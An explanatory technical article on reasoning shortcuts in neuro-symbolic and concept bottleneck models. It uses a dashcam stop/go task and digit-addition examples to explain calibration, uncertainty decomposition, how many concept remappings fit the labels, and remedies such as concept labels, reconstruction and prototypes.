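# Neural networks that are certain of badly learned concepts, and what uncertainty estimates can reveal about them

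## Learned concepts and the confidence attached to them

Most neural networks turn an input into an answer through layers of numbers that no person can read. Some networks first predict a set of concepts from an input such as a photograph, then work out the answer from those concepts. The concepts are variables with human-readable names such as "pedestrian" or "red light". Engineers build networks this way so that people can inspect the concepts behind a decision, correct a wrong one by hand, or reuse the concept detectors for another task. These uses all depend on the "pedestrian" variable responding to pedestrians. But a network can give correct answers through concepts that do not match their names, and still assign those concepts probabilities close to 1.

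*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) uses a simplified version of a task from the dashcam dataset BDD-OIA to explain how models that apply rules to learned concepts work and how they fail. In this task, a driving model receives a dashcam image and must output "stop" or "go". It reports whether each of three concepts (green light, red light and pedestrian) is present, then applies the rule that a pedestrian or a red light means stop and anything else means go.

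### From image to concepts to answer

The driving model has two parts. The concept extractor is a neural network that maps the image to a probability distribution over the concepts. The inference layer maps concepts to the label, which is the final answer. In this model, the inference layer is a rule that people wrote in advance. A concept extractor joined to logical rules or a program is called a neuro-symbolic predictor.

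Suppose that for some image the extractor outputs 0.9 for red light, 0.2 for pedestrian and 0.1 for green light. Three yes-or-no concepts allow eight combinations, or concept vectors. The probability of a label is the sum of the probabilities of all the concept vectors that the rules map to that label:

p(label | image) = Σ p(concept vector | image), over all concept vectors that the rules map to the label

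Green light does not appear in the rule, so its two values merge and four cases remain. If the extractor treats the concepts as independent given the image, their probabilities multiply.

| Red light | Pedestrian | Probability | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | stop |
| present | absent | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | stop |
| absent | present | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | stop |
| absent | absent | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | go |

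The first three rows add up to 0.92, so the model outputs "stop" with probability 0.92. (Some rule sets leave certain concept vectors without any label. The sum then needs rescaling so that the label probabilities add up to 1. The driving rule gives every vector exactly one label.)

Training adjusts the extractor to raise the probability of the correct label. The training data usually contain only images and labels. Recording what the driver did is cheap, but marking every pedestrian and traffic light in every image is expensive, so usually nobody does it. The extractor then never receives a correct value for "pedestrian". Training affects that variable only through the rule, by making the rule's output of "stop" or "go" more accurate.

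Three systems recur in research on such models, and they differ in how they use the rules. In *DeepProbLog*, Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018) treat the network's outputs as probabilities of facts in a logic program and compute the probability of an answer as the sum above. They trained a digit classifier on pairs of handwritten digits labelled only with their total, so a picture of a 3 and a picture of a 5 came with the label 8. The number of concept vectors doubles with each yes-or-no concept, so adding the terms one by one would soon become infeasible. The system therefore first compiles the rules into a compact diagram that reuses shared parts of the calculation.

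*A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) turns a rule into a training penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network's outputs satisfy the rule. For the image above, the penalty is −ln 0.92, or about 0.08, if the correct label is "stop", and −ln 0.08, or about 2.5, if it is "go". A predictor built on this penalty has a separate output for the label, and the rule is not applied after training. The predictor can therefore output both "pedestrian" and "go" for an unfamiliar image, whereas DeepProbLog assigns zero probability to answers that break the rules.

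*Logic Tensor Networks* (Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2020) replaces true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1, replaces "and" and "or" with arithmetic operations on those degrees, and trains the network to satisfy the rules as fully as possible. These degrees look like probabilities but don't always behave like them. Under a common choice of operations, "a or b" has the degree a + b − ab. If "red light" has degree 0.9 and "pedestrian" has degree 0.2, then "red light or pedestrian" has degree 0.92, which is also the probability of at least one if the two are independent. But "red light or red light" has degree 0.99, even though it means the same as "red light".

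These differences matter only when the extractor is uncertain. Marconato and colleagues point out that once the extractor assigns all its probability to one concept vector, each system outputs a label that ordinary logic allows for that vector.

A concept bottleneck model has the same two-part shape, but it learns the second part as well. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write it as f(g(x)), where g maps the image x to concepts and f maps concepts to the label. The inference layer f gets information about the image only through the concepts. The driving model would become a concept bottleneck model if the network had to learn from examples how much each concept counts towards stopping, instead of being given the stop rule.

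In the original version, unlike in most neuro-symbolic predictors, the training data include the correct concepts. Koh and colleagues used ten clinical findings, such as bone spurs, to grade arthritis in knee X-rays, and 112 attributes, such as wing colour, to identify 200 species of bird. One can train g and f independently, in sequence, or jointly. Joint training needs a weight that sets how much concept errors count relative to label errors, and when the weight is small, training mostly optimizes the extractor for predicting the label. On the birds, their jointly trained model got the species wrong 19.9% of the time, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network without a concept layer. It also got 3.1% of the concept values wrong, which they could measure only because the data included concept labels.

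Human concept labels are the weak point of the approach. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes several later variants that instead take labels from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. The concepts are then only as good as CLIP's scores for each image. Joint training can also cause leakage, in which concept activations carry information about the task label beyond what the named concepts contain.

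### Confidence, entropy and calibration

Confidence is the probability that a model assigns to its top choice. The driving model's confidence in "stop" is 0.92. For pedestrians, its top choice is "absent", with a confidence of 0.8.

Entropy measures how spread out a whole distribution is. For a yes-or-no variable with probability p it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

in bits. It reaches its maximum of 1 bit at p = 0.5, falls to 0.47 at 0.9 and to 0.08 at 0.99, and is zero when the model is certain. Both confidence and entropy describe only the model's output. A wrong prediction at 0.99 has the same low entropy as a right one.

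Calibration measures how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every value of p, a share p of its predictions with confidence p is correct. For example, of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. Real test sets are finite and confidences rarely repeat exactly, so researchers sort predictions into bins of similar confidence. Within each bin, they take the absolute difference between the average confidence and the share of correct predictions. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin.

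Take 200 predictions. The model makes 100 of them at confidence 0.9 and gets 80 right, a gap of 0.1. It makes the other 100 at confidence 0.6 and gets 60 right, a gap of zero. Each bin holds half the predictions, so

ECE = ½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0 = 0.05

ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. If all 100 of the predictions at 0.9 had been right, the model would have been too cautious instead of too sure, but the ECE would still be 0.05. *V-ECE* (2026) makes this point and splits the error into overconfident and underconfident parts.

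Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on how predictions are grouped into bins. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions with confidence 0.9, of which 80 are right, and 100 with confidence 0.6, of which 70 are right. Putting the two groups in separate bins gives an ECE of 0.1. Putting them in one bin gives an ECE of 0, because average confidence and accuracy are both 0.75. A model with a low ECE can also still be useless. If one image in ten contains a pedestrian, a detector that outputs 0.1 for every image is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish images with pedestrians from images without them.

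The modern study of calibration in neural networks owes much to *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), which found that the deep networks of the day were overconfident. A 110-layer image classifier had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.5% on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, while a much older and shallower design had 4.9%. The paper's remedy was temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a single number before turning them into probabilities. Fitting that number on held-out labelled images reduced the deep network's ECE to 1.3% without changing any of its predicted classes.

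The 2017 finding of overconfidence no longer holds in general for image classifiers. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that newer designs tend to be underconfident on images like those they were trained on. The newer ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of test images correctly with an ECE of 0.094, while the older Vision Transformer classified 81.8% correctly with an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016. But a correction fitted on one kind of image may not work on another. On heavily corrupted images, recalibration could worsen calibration, and at the strongest corruption it raised the ECE of EVA, another new design, by 0.034.

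Language models that state their confidence in words or numbers show no single pattern either. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) measured an average confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79% across eleven models, with overconfidence on hard tests and underconfidence on easy ones. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scored fifteen models by the average squared gap between stated probability and outcome, which doesn't require grouping answers into bins. Five models did worse than random guessing among four options with a stated confidence of 25%, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

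The widest gap between stated confidence and actual success comes from research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. For the 87 conjectures that passed an audit, its average estimate was 0.617, but it resolved nine, a rate of 0.103. Yet when a resolved conjecture was compared with an unresolved one, the resolved one had the higher estimate about 71% of the time. Confidence can therefore be far too high overall and still help identify which predictions are more likely to be right, and the same may hold when the predictions are concepts.

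### Confidence in the answer and confidence in the concepts

All these measurements concern final answers, which researchers can check against a known result. The driving model makes four predictions for each image, one label and three concepts, and each has its own calibration. Researchers can check the calibration of "stop" with labels alone, but to check "pedestrian", or to apply temperature scaling to it, they need images in which somebody has marked the pedestrians. Those annotations are usually missing when a model is trained only on labels.

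Label confidence cannot replace confidence in the concepts. If the driving model assigns a probability of 0.9 to a red light and 0.2 to a pedestrian, its probability for "stop" is 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92. If it assigns 0.8 and 0.6, the probability is also 1 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.92. A pedestrian is unlikely in the first case and more likely than not in the second, but the label probability alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

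In a more extreme hypothetical case, every image in the test set shows a pedestrian and no red light, but the model always outputs red light with probability 1 and pedestrian with probability 0. Its label is always "stop", which is correct, and it is always certain, so its label ECE is zero. Its ECE on pedestrians is 1, the worst possible value.

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, draw the same distinction for learned inference layers. A model can be well calibrated on labels while its concept detections are spurious, and its explanation of its answer is then unreliable. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of Their Reasoning Shortcuts*, argue that if such a model is always sure of its concepts, users cannot tell which ones to distrust.

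### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

A network may estimate a 0.5 probability that an image contains a pedestrian for two different reasons. Fog may hide the pavement so that nobody could tell from the image whether a person is standing there. This uncertainty lies in the data and is called aleatoric. Or the image may be clear, but the training data do not determine which of several possible "pedestrian" detectors is right. This uncertainty is called epistemic, and more information, such as a few images with marked pedestrians, could remove it.

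A single network gives no way to separate the two. Its one output comes from one fixed set of parameters, as if those were known to be right. The usual approach is to train several detectors and compare them. Let detector m output probability p_m for a concept, and let p̄ be the average over all M detectors. Then

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(p_m) + [H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ H(p_m)]

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, the average entropy of the individual detectors. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), which traces this split to Depeweg and colleagues, explains that fixing one detector removes all doubt about which detector is right, so the remaining entropy must come from the data. It averages over the detectors because the right one is unknown. The term in square brackets is the epistemic part. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty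 Quantification* (2024) identifies it as the mutual information between the outcome and the choice of model, which measures how much one would learn about the outcome by finding out which model is correct. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez apply the same formula to each concept separately.

Three pairs of pedestrian detectors, all looking at one image, show how it behaves.

| Outputs of the two detectors | Average | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
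|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The first two pairs have the same average prediction and total uncertainty. In the first pair, the detectors make nearly certain but opposite predictions, so almost all of the uncertainty is epistemic. In the second, both detectors give 0.5, so the epistemic part is zero. Someone who saw only the average of 0.5 would miss this difference and have no hint that a few concept labels might resolve the disagreement in the first pair.

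The two parts of the formula don't reliably measure what their names suggest. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) argues that mutual information, the epistemic part, measures divergence between models more than it measures ignorance, and advises caution in using it. For example, two detectors that have learned nothing and output 0.5 for every image get an epistemic uncertainty of zero. A more dangerous case for a driving model is two detectors that have learned the same wrong meaning of "pedestrian" from the same labels. If both output 0.99, the formula gives almost no uncertainty of either kind.

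## How a network can be right about the answer and wrong about its concepts

Two detectors can learn the same wrong meaning of "pedestrian" because correct labels don't rule it out. The driving model must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. Suppose its concept extractor reports every pedestrian as a red light and every red light as a pedestrian. The model still stops in exactly the right images, so training on "stop" and "go" labels doesn't penalize the swap.

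The mistake matters once the concepts are used for something else. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) imagine reusing the extractor in an autonomous ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency. When a pedestrian is in the road, the extractor outputs "red light", so the ambulance drives on. The original car's explanations are wrong too, since they give a red light as the reason it stopped for a pedestrian.

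### Remappings and reasoning shortcuts

To define this kind of error, let g be the true concept vector of an image, for example (no green light, no red light, pedestrian), and let c be the vector that the extractor reports. A concept remapping is a function α from true vectors to reported ones, so c = α(g). For a perfect extractor α is the identity, α(g) = g. Let β be the rule that turns a concept vector into a label. A reasoning shortcut is a remapping other than the identity for which

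β(α(g)) = β(g) for every true concept vector g in the training data

In the example, α turns (no green light, no red light, pedestrian) into (no green light, red light, no pedestrian). The rule β gives "stop" for both.

Swapping the two names is only one of the shortcuts in this task. An extractor could also get every label right by outputting "red light" whenever a red light or a pedestrian is present, and never outputting "pedestrian".

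### Why more data may not help

Reasoning shortcuts can arise even when the labels are free of errors, the rule is correct and the training set is huge. Suppose the rule gives two concept vectors, a and b, the same label. An extractor that outputs b for every image whose true vector is a, but is otherwise perfect, fits the labels exactly as well as the perfect extractor, because moving probability from a to b doesn't change the total for their shared label. This is true for any number of training images.

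In statistical terms, the extractor is not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind cannot determine it. In their 2026 survey, Marconato and colleagues derive this for any rule that is not one-to-one on the concepts behind the training labels. They also report a related theorem by Yang and colleagues (2024), which shows that with a flexible enough extractor, the label loss can be zero while the concept loss grows without limit. The concept loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the extractor gives to the true concept vector, so it becomes infinite when the extractor is certain of a wrong one.

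This argument requires only that the labels depend on the image through the concepts alone. Counting the shortcuts exactly requires two more assumptions. One is that each image determines its concepts, which excludes images where a pedestrian is hidden in fog. The other is that each concept vector has exactly one label, which excludes rules that permit either driving on or turning left.

If the extractor can also represent any function, and the training data contain every concept vector, the count is simple. Let M be the number of concept vectors that share a label. Each of them can go to any of the M without changing the label, so that label contributes a factor of M^M, and the factors for all labels multiply. In the driving task, six of the eight vectors mean "stop" and two mean "go". The number of remappings that fit is

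6⁶ × 2² = 46,656 × 4 = 186,624

and only one of them is the identity.

When the count is exactly one, any extractor that fits the labels perfectly has also learned the right concepts, provided the model meets a condition given in the survey. Mixing concept vectors that have different labels must make the model less confident in its answer than a single vector would. DeepProbLog meets this condition.

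A large count shows that shortcuts exist, but training might still find the right concepts. Marconato and colleagues tested this in the 2023 paper on two tasks, the parity of three bits (whether the number of ones is odd) and the sum of two handwritten digits, with every combination of concepts in the training data. They trained DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks repeatedly until each had 30 models that fitted the labels almost perfectly. On parity, all of these models had learned a shortcut. On addition, 97% of the DeepProbLog models, 83% of the semantic loss models and all of the Logic Tensor Networks had learned one.

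When the researchers made the network process each bit or digit separately, the figure fell to zero in every case. Separate processing prevents the network from mixing up the left and right digits, for instance. It works for the parity of three bits, but it would not be enough for two. If a single detector gets every bit backwards, the parity of three bits changes and the network's answer no longer matches the label, but the parity of two bits stays the same, so the labels can't be used to detect the error.

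### Sixty ways to read four digits

A smaller version of the addition task, adapted from the survey, allows a complete count by hand. One classifier reads each digit image on its own and outputs a value from 0 to 9. The training set has only two kinds of example: a 4 and a 5 with the label 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the label 5. Write α(4) for the value that the classifier gives to images of a 4, and likewise for the other digits. The labels require only that

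α(4) + α(5) = 9 and α(3) + α(2) = 5

The first equation has ten solutions, since α(4) can be any digit from 0 to 9, and the second has six, since α(3) can be any digit from 0 to 5. That makes 10 × 6 = 60 remappings, of which 59 are shortcuts. One shortcut maps 4 to 3, 5 to 6, 3 to 4 and 2 to 1.

A second label for each pair narrows the choice. It could be the product of the two digits or whether the first digit is larger than the second.

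| Labels for each pair | Ways to read 4 and 5 | Ways to read 3 and 2 | Remappings that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10 | 6 | 60 |
| Sum, and whether the first digit is larger | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| Sum and product | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Marconato and colleagues mistakenly state in the survey that the sum and product together leave only the correct reading. If the classifier reads 4 as 5 and 5 as 4, the sum is still 9 and the product is still 20. Swapping 2 and 3 likewise preserves 5 and 6. Each swap can occur independently, which gives four remappings, including the correct one. Addition and multiplication both ignore the order of the digits, so neither can reveal a swap within a pair. The comparison depends on the order, so including it rules out the swaps.

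More varied pairs can also determine the digits' values without a second label. The survey adds one pair of two 5s, labelled 10, and another of a 5 and a 3, labelled 8. The pair of 5s forces α(5) = 5. The original pair then determines the value of 4, and the pair with a 5 and a 3 determines the value of 3, which in turn determines the value of 2.

### Swapped concepts, merged concepts and spurious features

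One could reply that the names don't matter much. If the network has learned to call pedestrians "red light" and red lights "pedestrian", an engineer can look at a few annotated images after training and swap the names.

Renaming the outputs corrects some shortcuts. Of the 60 remappings, 36 give the four digits four different values, so someone with one annotated image of each digit could write a table that recovers the right readings. The other 24 give two digits the same value. For example, the classifier may read 4 as 5, 5 as 4, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4. The sums are right, but an output of 4 can mean either a 5 or a 2, and no table can recover which. Similarly, if a "red light" concept activates for both red lights and pedestrians, renaming it doesn't separate them.

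Renaming can also fail when no concepts have merged. Suppose the driving model swaps pedestrians and red lights only when a green light is visible. The true concept vector can still be recovered from the reported one, but what "pedestrian" means depends on whether there is a green light. Correcting this requires a table that maps whole reported vectors to true ones, and someone must annotate enough images to fill it in. According to the survey, renaming works if the learned concepts differ from the true ones only in their order and in a one-to-one relabeling of each concept's values, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

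The split of 36 to 24 does not measure how often training produces mergers, because training does not draw remappings at random. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, give some evidence from MNIST-EvenOdd, an addition task that uses only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. They measured collapse, the share of concept values that the network never reports. Without any remedy, collapse averaged between 0.67 and 0.79 for DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks, so the networks used only two or three of the ten digit values, and renaming those values could not have corrected the error.

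The difference between swapping and merging matches the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's distinction between discriminating, which is judging whether two inputs are the same or different, and identifying, which is assigning an input to its category by name. Harnad drew this distinction in 1990 when he posed the symbol grounding problem, the question of how symbols inside a system get their meaning from the world and not just from other symbols. Labels that depend only on sums don't guarantee that a classifier can do either. A classifier that swaps 4 and 5 can discriminate between them but identifies both wrongly. If it outputs 4 for both a 2 and a 5, it can't even discriminate between them.

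Both kinds of shortcut differ from the better-known problem of spurious image features. Image classifiers often rely on watermarks, backgrounds or the text printed on X-ray scans, and a "pedestrian" detector that responds to zebra crossings would have the same fault. It will miss a pedestrian on a country road, so the model may give the wrong label and drive on. More varied images would expose the fault and help to correct it. This detector isn't a concept remapping in the sense defined above, because it can report different concepts for two images with the same true concepts. By contrast, a detector that reports pedestrians as red lights may recognize people well wherever they stand, and the model's labels stay correct on every new image to which the same rule applies.

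### Finding shortcuts before training

Engineers can count remappings before they commit to a design, because they need only the rule and a list of the concept combinations in the training data, not a trained network. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for this as part of rsbench, a collection of tasks on which models are prone to shortcuts. The tasks cover arithmetic with handwritten digits, logical patterns of coloured shapes, and driving. Most come with a generator that can produce unusual test images, since shortcuts do the most damage when conditions change.

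The suite separates two sources of ambiguity. In some tasks, the training data leave out combinations that would have removed the ambiguity, as in the example with four digits. If the training set for digit addition covers every sum from 0 to 18, the only shortcuts left come from the order of the digits, and reading each digit separately removes them. Other tasks, such as the driving tasks, have rules that remain ambiguous even if the training data include every combination of lights and pedestrians.

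Listing every remapping soon becomes impossible as the number of concepts grows. Three yes-or-no concepts have eight vectors and 8⁸ possible remappings, about 17 million. Four concepts have 16¹⁶, about 18 billion billion. The rsbench tool countrss avoids the list by representing a remapping as a grid of zeros and ones that records which true value goes to which reported value. It expresses the requirement that all labels stay correct as a logical formula about the grid. A program then estimates how many remappings satisfy the formula, with a stated margin of error and a stated probability of being within it. This works only if the extractor handles the parts of the input separately, because the formula would otherwise be far too large for current programs.

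Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, study where the extra solutions come from by treating the task as a puzzle in which each output of the network must receive a concept value and the rules restrict the choices. Shortcuts then correspond to symmetries, which are rearrangements of the values that still satisfy every restriction.

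In their opening example, four outputs must take the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, each once. The first and last must add up to 3, and so must the middle two. There are eight solutions. Either pair can take 0 and 3 while the other takes 1 and 2, and each pair can appear in either order. Because the two restrictions have no output in common, fixing the order of one pair does nothing for the other. If someone supplies the correct value of the second output, two solutions remain. (The paper's introduction gives four at this point, but its appendix has the correct number.)

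One test for shortcuts is to swap two concept values in a valid solution. If the result is also valid, the task has a shortcut. Takemura and colleagues prove that every shortcut-free task of this kind passes the test, but some tasks with shortcuts pass it too. Suppose three outputs take the values 0, 1 and 2, and each output must be one higher than the one before, with 0 following 2. The solutions are (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1). Swapping any two values breaks a restriction, but shifting all three by one step gives another valid solution, so the task has a shortcut even though its restrictions link all the outputs.

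The example with four digits shows this too. If we add only the pair of a 5 and a 3, labelled 8, to the two original sums, the three sums connect all four digits, but six remappings still fit. For example, starting from the correct reading, raising the values of 5 and 2 by one and lowering those of 4 and 3 by one keeps every sum correct. Once the value of any one digit is fixed, the sums determine the other three.

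Checking that a task has no shortcuts is hard in general. One wrong remapping that fits proves that a shortcut exists, and checking it takes little time, but proving that there are no shortcuts may require ruling out a huge number of candidates. Takemura and colleagues show that the problem is coNP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. Finding the smallest set of corrections that removes all shortcuts is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case of that problem quickly either.

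Their program nevertheless took at most about half a second on each of the eight rsbench tasks they tried. When they required a different value for each output, two tasks had no shortcuts left. One was MNIST-Half, which uses sums of the digits 0 to 4. Both of its shortcuts gave two digits the same value, so the requirement ruled them out. On the two driving tasks, the program reached its limit of 10,000 shortcuts even with this requirement. The researchers had given it only a few made-up examples for those tasks, and a full training set might leave fewer shortcuts. Still, removing the shortcuts from BDD-OIA, the task based on real dashcam images, took 21 corrections, which meant supplying the right value for every one of its 21 outputs.

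### Remedies and their costs

Concept labels directly rule out incorrect remappings. In the example with four digits, one annotated image of a 4 leads to α(4) = 4 and therefore α(5) = 5, which cuts the 60 remappings to six. An annotated image of a 2 leaves only the correct one. Two labels are enough because the same classifier reads every digit separately and should recognize other 4s and 2s after seeing one of each.

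In real scenes, an extractor that processes the whole image at once can learn the right concepts for the annotated combinations and the wrong ones for the rest. In the worst case, someone must annotate every combination, and 21 yes-or-no concepts have more than two million combinations. Annotations from a pretrained model such as CLIP are cheaper, but the survey warns that such models can get even basic concepts wrong.

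In the 2023 paper, Marconato and colleagues added concept labels when training DeepProbLog on BDD-OIA. They scored the model by F1, which combines the share of a detector's reports that are right with the share of real cases it finds, with 1 as a perfect score. Trained on the driving actions alone, the model scored 0.71 on actions and 0.39 on concepts. Concept labels raised the concept score to 0.61 but lowered the action score to 0.68. Part of the problem was that annotators had marked the concepts that justify a left turn as absent in many images where the car could turn left.

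Extra tasks can replace concept labels, since the concepts must then satisfy several rules at once. The same paper trained models on the sum and the product of digits, using a different set of pairs from the example above. With the sum alone, the concept F1 was 0 for all three systems. With the product alone, it ranged from 0.38 to 0.78, and with both it was at least 0.98. This approach requires a second set of labels and a second task that happens to separate the right concepts. A sensible choice of task can easily fall short, as shown by the four remappings that satisfy both the sum and product of 4, 5, 3 and 2.

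Engineers can also tighten the rule. The survey suggests adding that a red light and a green light never appear together, to stop the driving model from confusing pedestrians with red lights. If the training data contain every combination the new rule permits, four vectors mean "stop" and two mean "go", so the number of remappings falls from 186,624 to 4⁴ × 2² = 1,024. The confusion is still possible, because when a pedestrian stands beside a green light, a flexible extractor can report a red light and leave out the green one. In other tasks, such as learning digits through addition, the rules are fixed and can't be tightened.

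Reconstruction needs no additional labels. A second network, the decoder, is trained to redraw the input from the extractor's concepts, together with some variables for style, such as the slant of the handwriting. If the extractor gives a 2 and a 5 the same value, the decoder lacks the information to draw the right one. In the ideal case, redrawing each digit separately rules out the 24 mergers and leaves 36 remappings. It does not rule out swaps, because a decoder can learn to draw a 5 whenever it receives a 4.

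Reconstruction works less well in practice than in the ideal case. On MNIST-EvenOdd, reconstruction alone left the concept F1 near zero for all three systems in the 2023 experiments. Combining it with concept labels and a penalty that encourages the network to use all digit values raised the score to 0.96 for DeepProbLog and 0.99 for Logic Tensor Networks, but only to 0.47 for the semantic loss. Dashcam images are much harder to reconstruct than digits. According to the survey, the decoder would need extra information such as object outlines, which are themselves a form of annotation.

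Prototypes help a network make better use of a few concept labels. Andolfi and Giunchiglia train a network to turn each image into a point in a space with many dimensions. The prototype of a concept is the average of the points for its annotated examples. For a new image, the model converts the squared distances to the prototypes into probabilities, with the nearest prototype getting the highest probability. The model also has to satisfy the rule on all the images without concept labels. An ordinary network learns from those images only through the rule, but with prototypes, each update also depends on how close the image already is to the annotated examples. This makes it harder for the rule to move a 5 towards the examples of a 2.

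With one annotated image per digit on MNIST-EvenOdd, prototypes raised DeepProbLog's concept F1 from 0.04 to 0.96. First training an ordinary extractor on the same images and more than 150 altered copies gave only 0.55. On Kand-Logic, a task about patterns of coloured shapes, prototypes raised the score from 0.25 to 0.94. The ordinary extractor with altered copies reached 0.91 there, so less of that gain is due to the prototypes themselves.

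The method helped far less on real driving images. With 126 annotated images from BDD-OIA, the concept F1 rose from 0.08 to 0.16. Collapse fell from 0.82 to 0.35, so the model used many more combinations of concepts but still got most of them wrong. (Unaided DeepProbLog's 0.08 is far below the 0.39 in the 2023 paper, so the two papers' scores are not comparable.) On Kand-Logic, DeepProbLog's score dropped from 0.94 to 0.65 when one concept had no annotated image, and to 0.42 when two had none.

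Andolfi and Giunchiglia prove that one example per concept can remove as many shortcuts as annotating every image in which the concept appears. The proof assumes that the network already places the images of each concept in a separate cluster. This rules out mergers, so one example is enough to name each cluster. Handwritten digits and simple shapes may nearly satisfy this assumption. In street scenes, concepts overlap in the same image, and the low scores on BDD-OIA suggest that the assumption fails there.

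Processing each object separately is the easiest remedy where it is possible. Suppose that each detector in the driving model could respond only to its own kind of object, and that the training data contained every combination of objects. The pedestrian detector would then have to detect the pedestrian in an image with no red light, so the model could no longer confuse pedestrians with red lights. Separating objects in real images usually requires boxes drawn around them, either by people or by another network that makes mistakes. Even perfect separation would leave four possible remappings, because the rule never uses green lights. The green-light detector could be right, reversed, always on or always off without changing any label.

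## Why the network is certain of the wrong concept

Trained extractors tend to put nearly all their probability on one of the remappings that fit the labels, even when it is wrong. The labels don't favour that remapping over the others. For a pedestrian in the road, an extractor could give half its probability to "pedestrian" and half to "red light". The model would still stop, and anyone who looked at the concepts would see the doubt. Extractors tend to settle on one remapping because of the way training moves probability around.

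### How a small lead becomes certainty

A concept vector is consistent if the rule maps it to the correct label. The total probability of all consistent vectors, Z, is also the model's probability for the correct label. Training minimizes −ln Z, which depends only on this total and not on how it is divided among the consistent vectors.

Suppose the extractor gives each concept vector c a score and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax, which takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. Raising the score of c slightly increases p(c) at the rate p(c)(1 − p(c)) and lowers the probability of every other vector c′ at the rate p(c)p(c′). If c is consistent, Z therefore grows at the rate p(c)(1 − Z). If it isn't, Z shrinks at the rate p(c)Z. Dividing by Z gives the slope of ln Z, which determines how far a training step moves each score:

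slope for a consistent vector = p(c) × (1/Z − 1)

slope for any other vector = −p(c)

The factor in brackets is the same for all consistent vectors, so each one gains in proportion to the probability it already has.

Take an image with a pedestrian and no red light, labelled "stop", and ignore the green light. Because of its random starting weights, the extractor happens to give 0.30 to "red light only", 0.20 to "pedestrian only", 0.10 to both and 0.40 to neither. Z is 0.60, and the slopes are 0.20, 0.13, 0.07 and −0.40. The wrong vector at 0.30 gains faster than the correct one at 0.20, so its lead widens, and the wider lead makes it gain faster still. If training adjusts the four scores directly, in very small steps, the probabilities develop like this:

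| Z | Red light only (wrong) | Pedestrian only (correct) | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.400 |
| 0.900 | 0.528 | 0.265 | 0.106 | 0.100 |
| 0.990 | 0.738 | 0.192 | 0.060 | 0.010 |
| 0.999 | 0.883 | 0.091 | 0.025 | 0.001 |

At first the correct vector also gains probability, because all three consistent vectors take it from "neither". Once "neither" has little left, the wrong vector grows at the expense of the correct one. The slopes shrink towards zero as Z approaches 1, and at Z = 1 learning would stop, however the probability was split among the consistent vectors. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) therefore describes ordinary gradient training as having no mechanism for escaping a shortcut.

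A network can minimize the loss without being certain of its concepts. Marconato and colleagues prove that any mixture of remappings that fit the labels also fits them, provided that each image determines its concepts and each concept vector has one label. An even split between "pedestrian" and "red light" would have fit the labels equally well, but training started from an uneven split and moved further from an even one.

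Zombori, Rissaki and colleagues (2023) proved the general version for a single-layer network with a softmax in *Towards Unbiased Exploration in Partial Label Learning*. When such a network trains on one example with several acceptable answers, all the probability ends up on the answer that was most probable at the start, or is split equally among answers that tied for most probable. The result is only approximate for networks with hidden layers, but they saw the same behaviour in a network with ten hidden layers.

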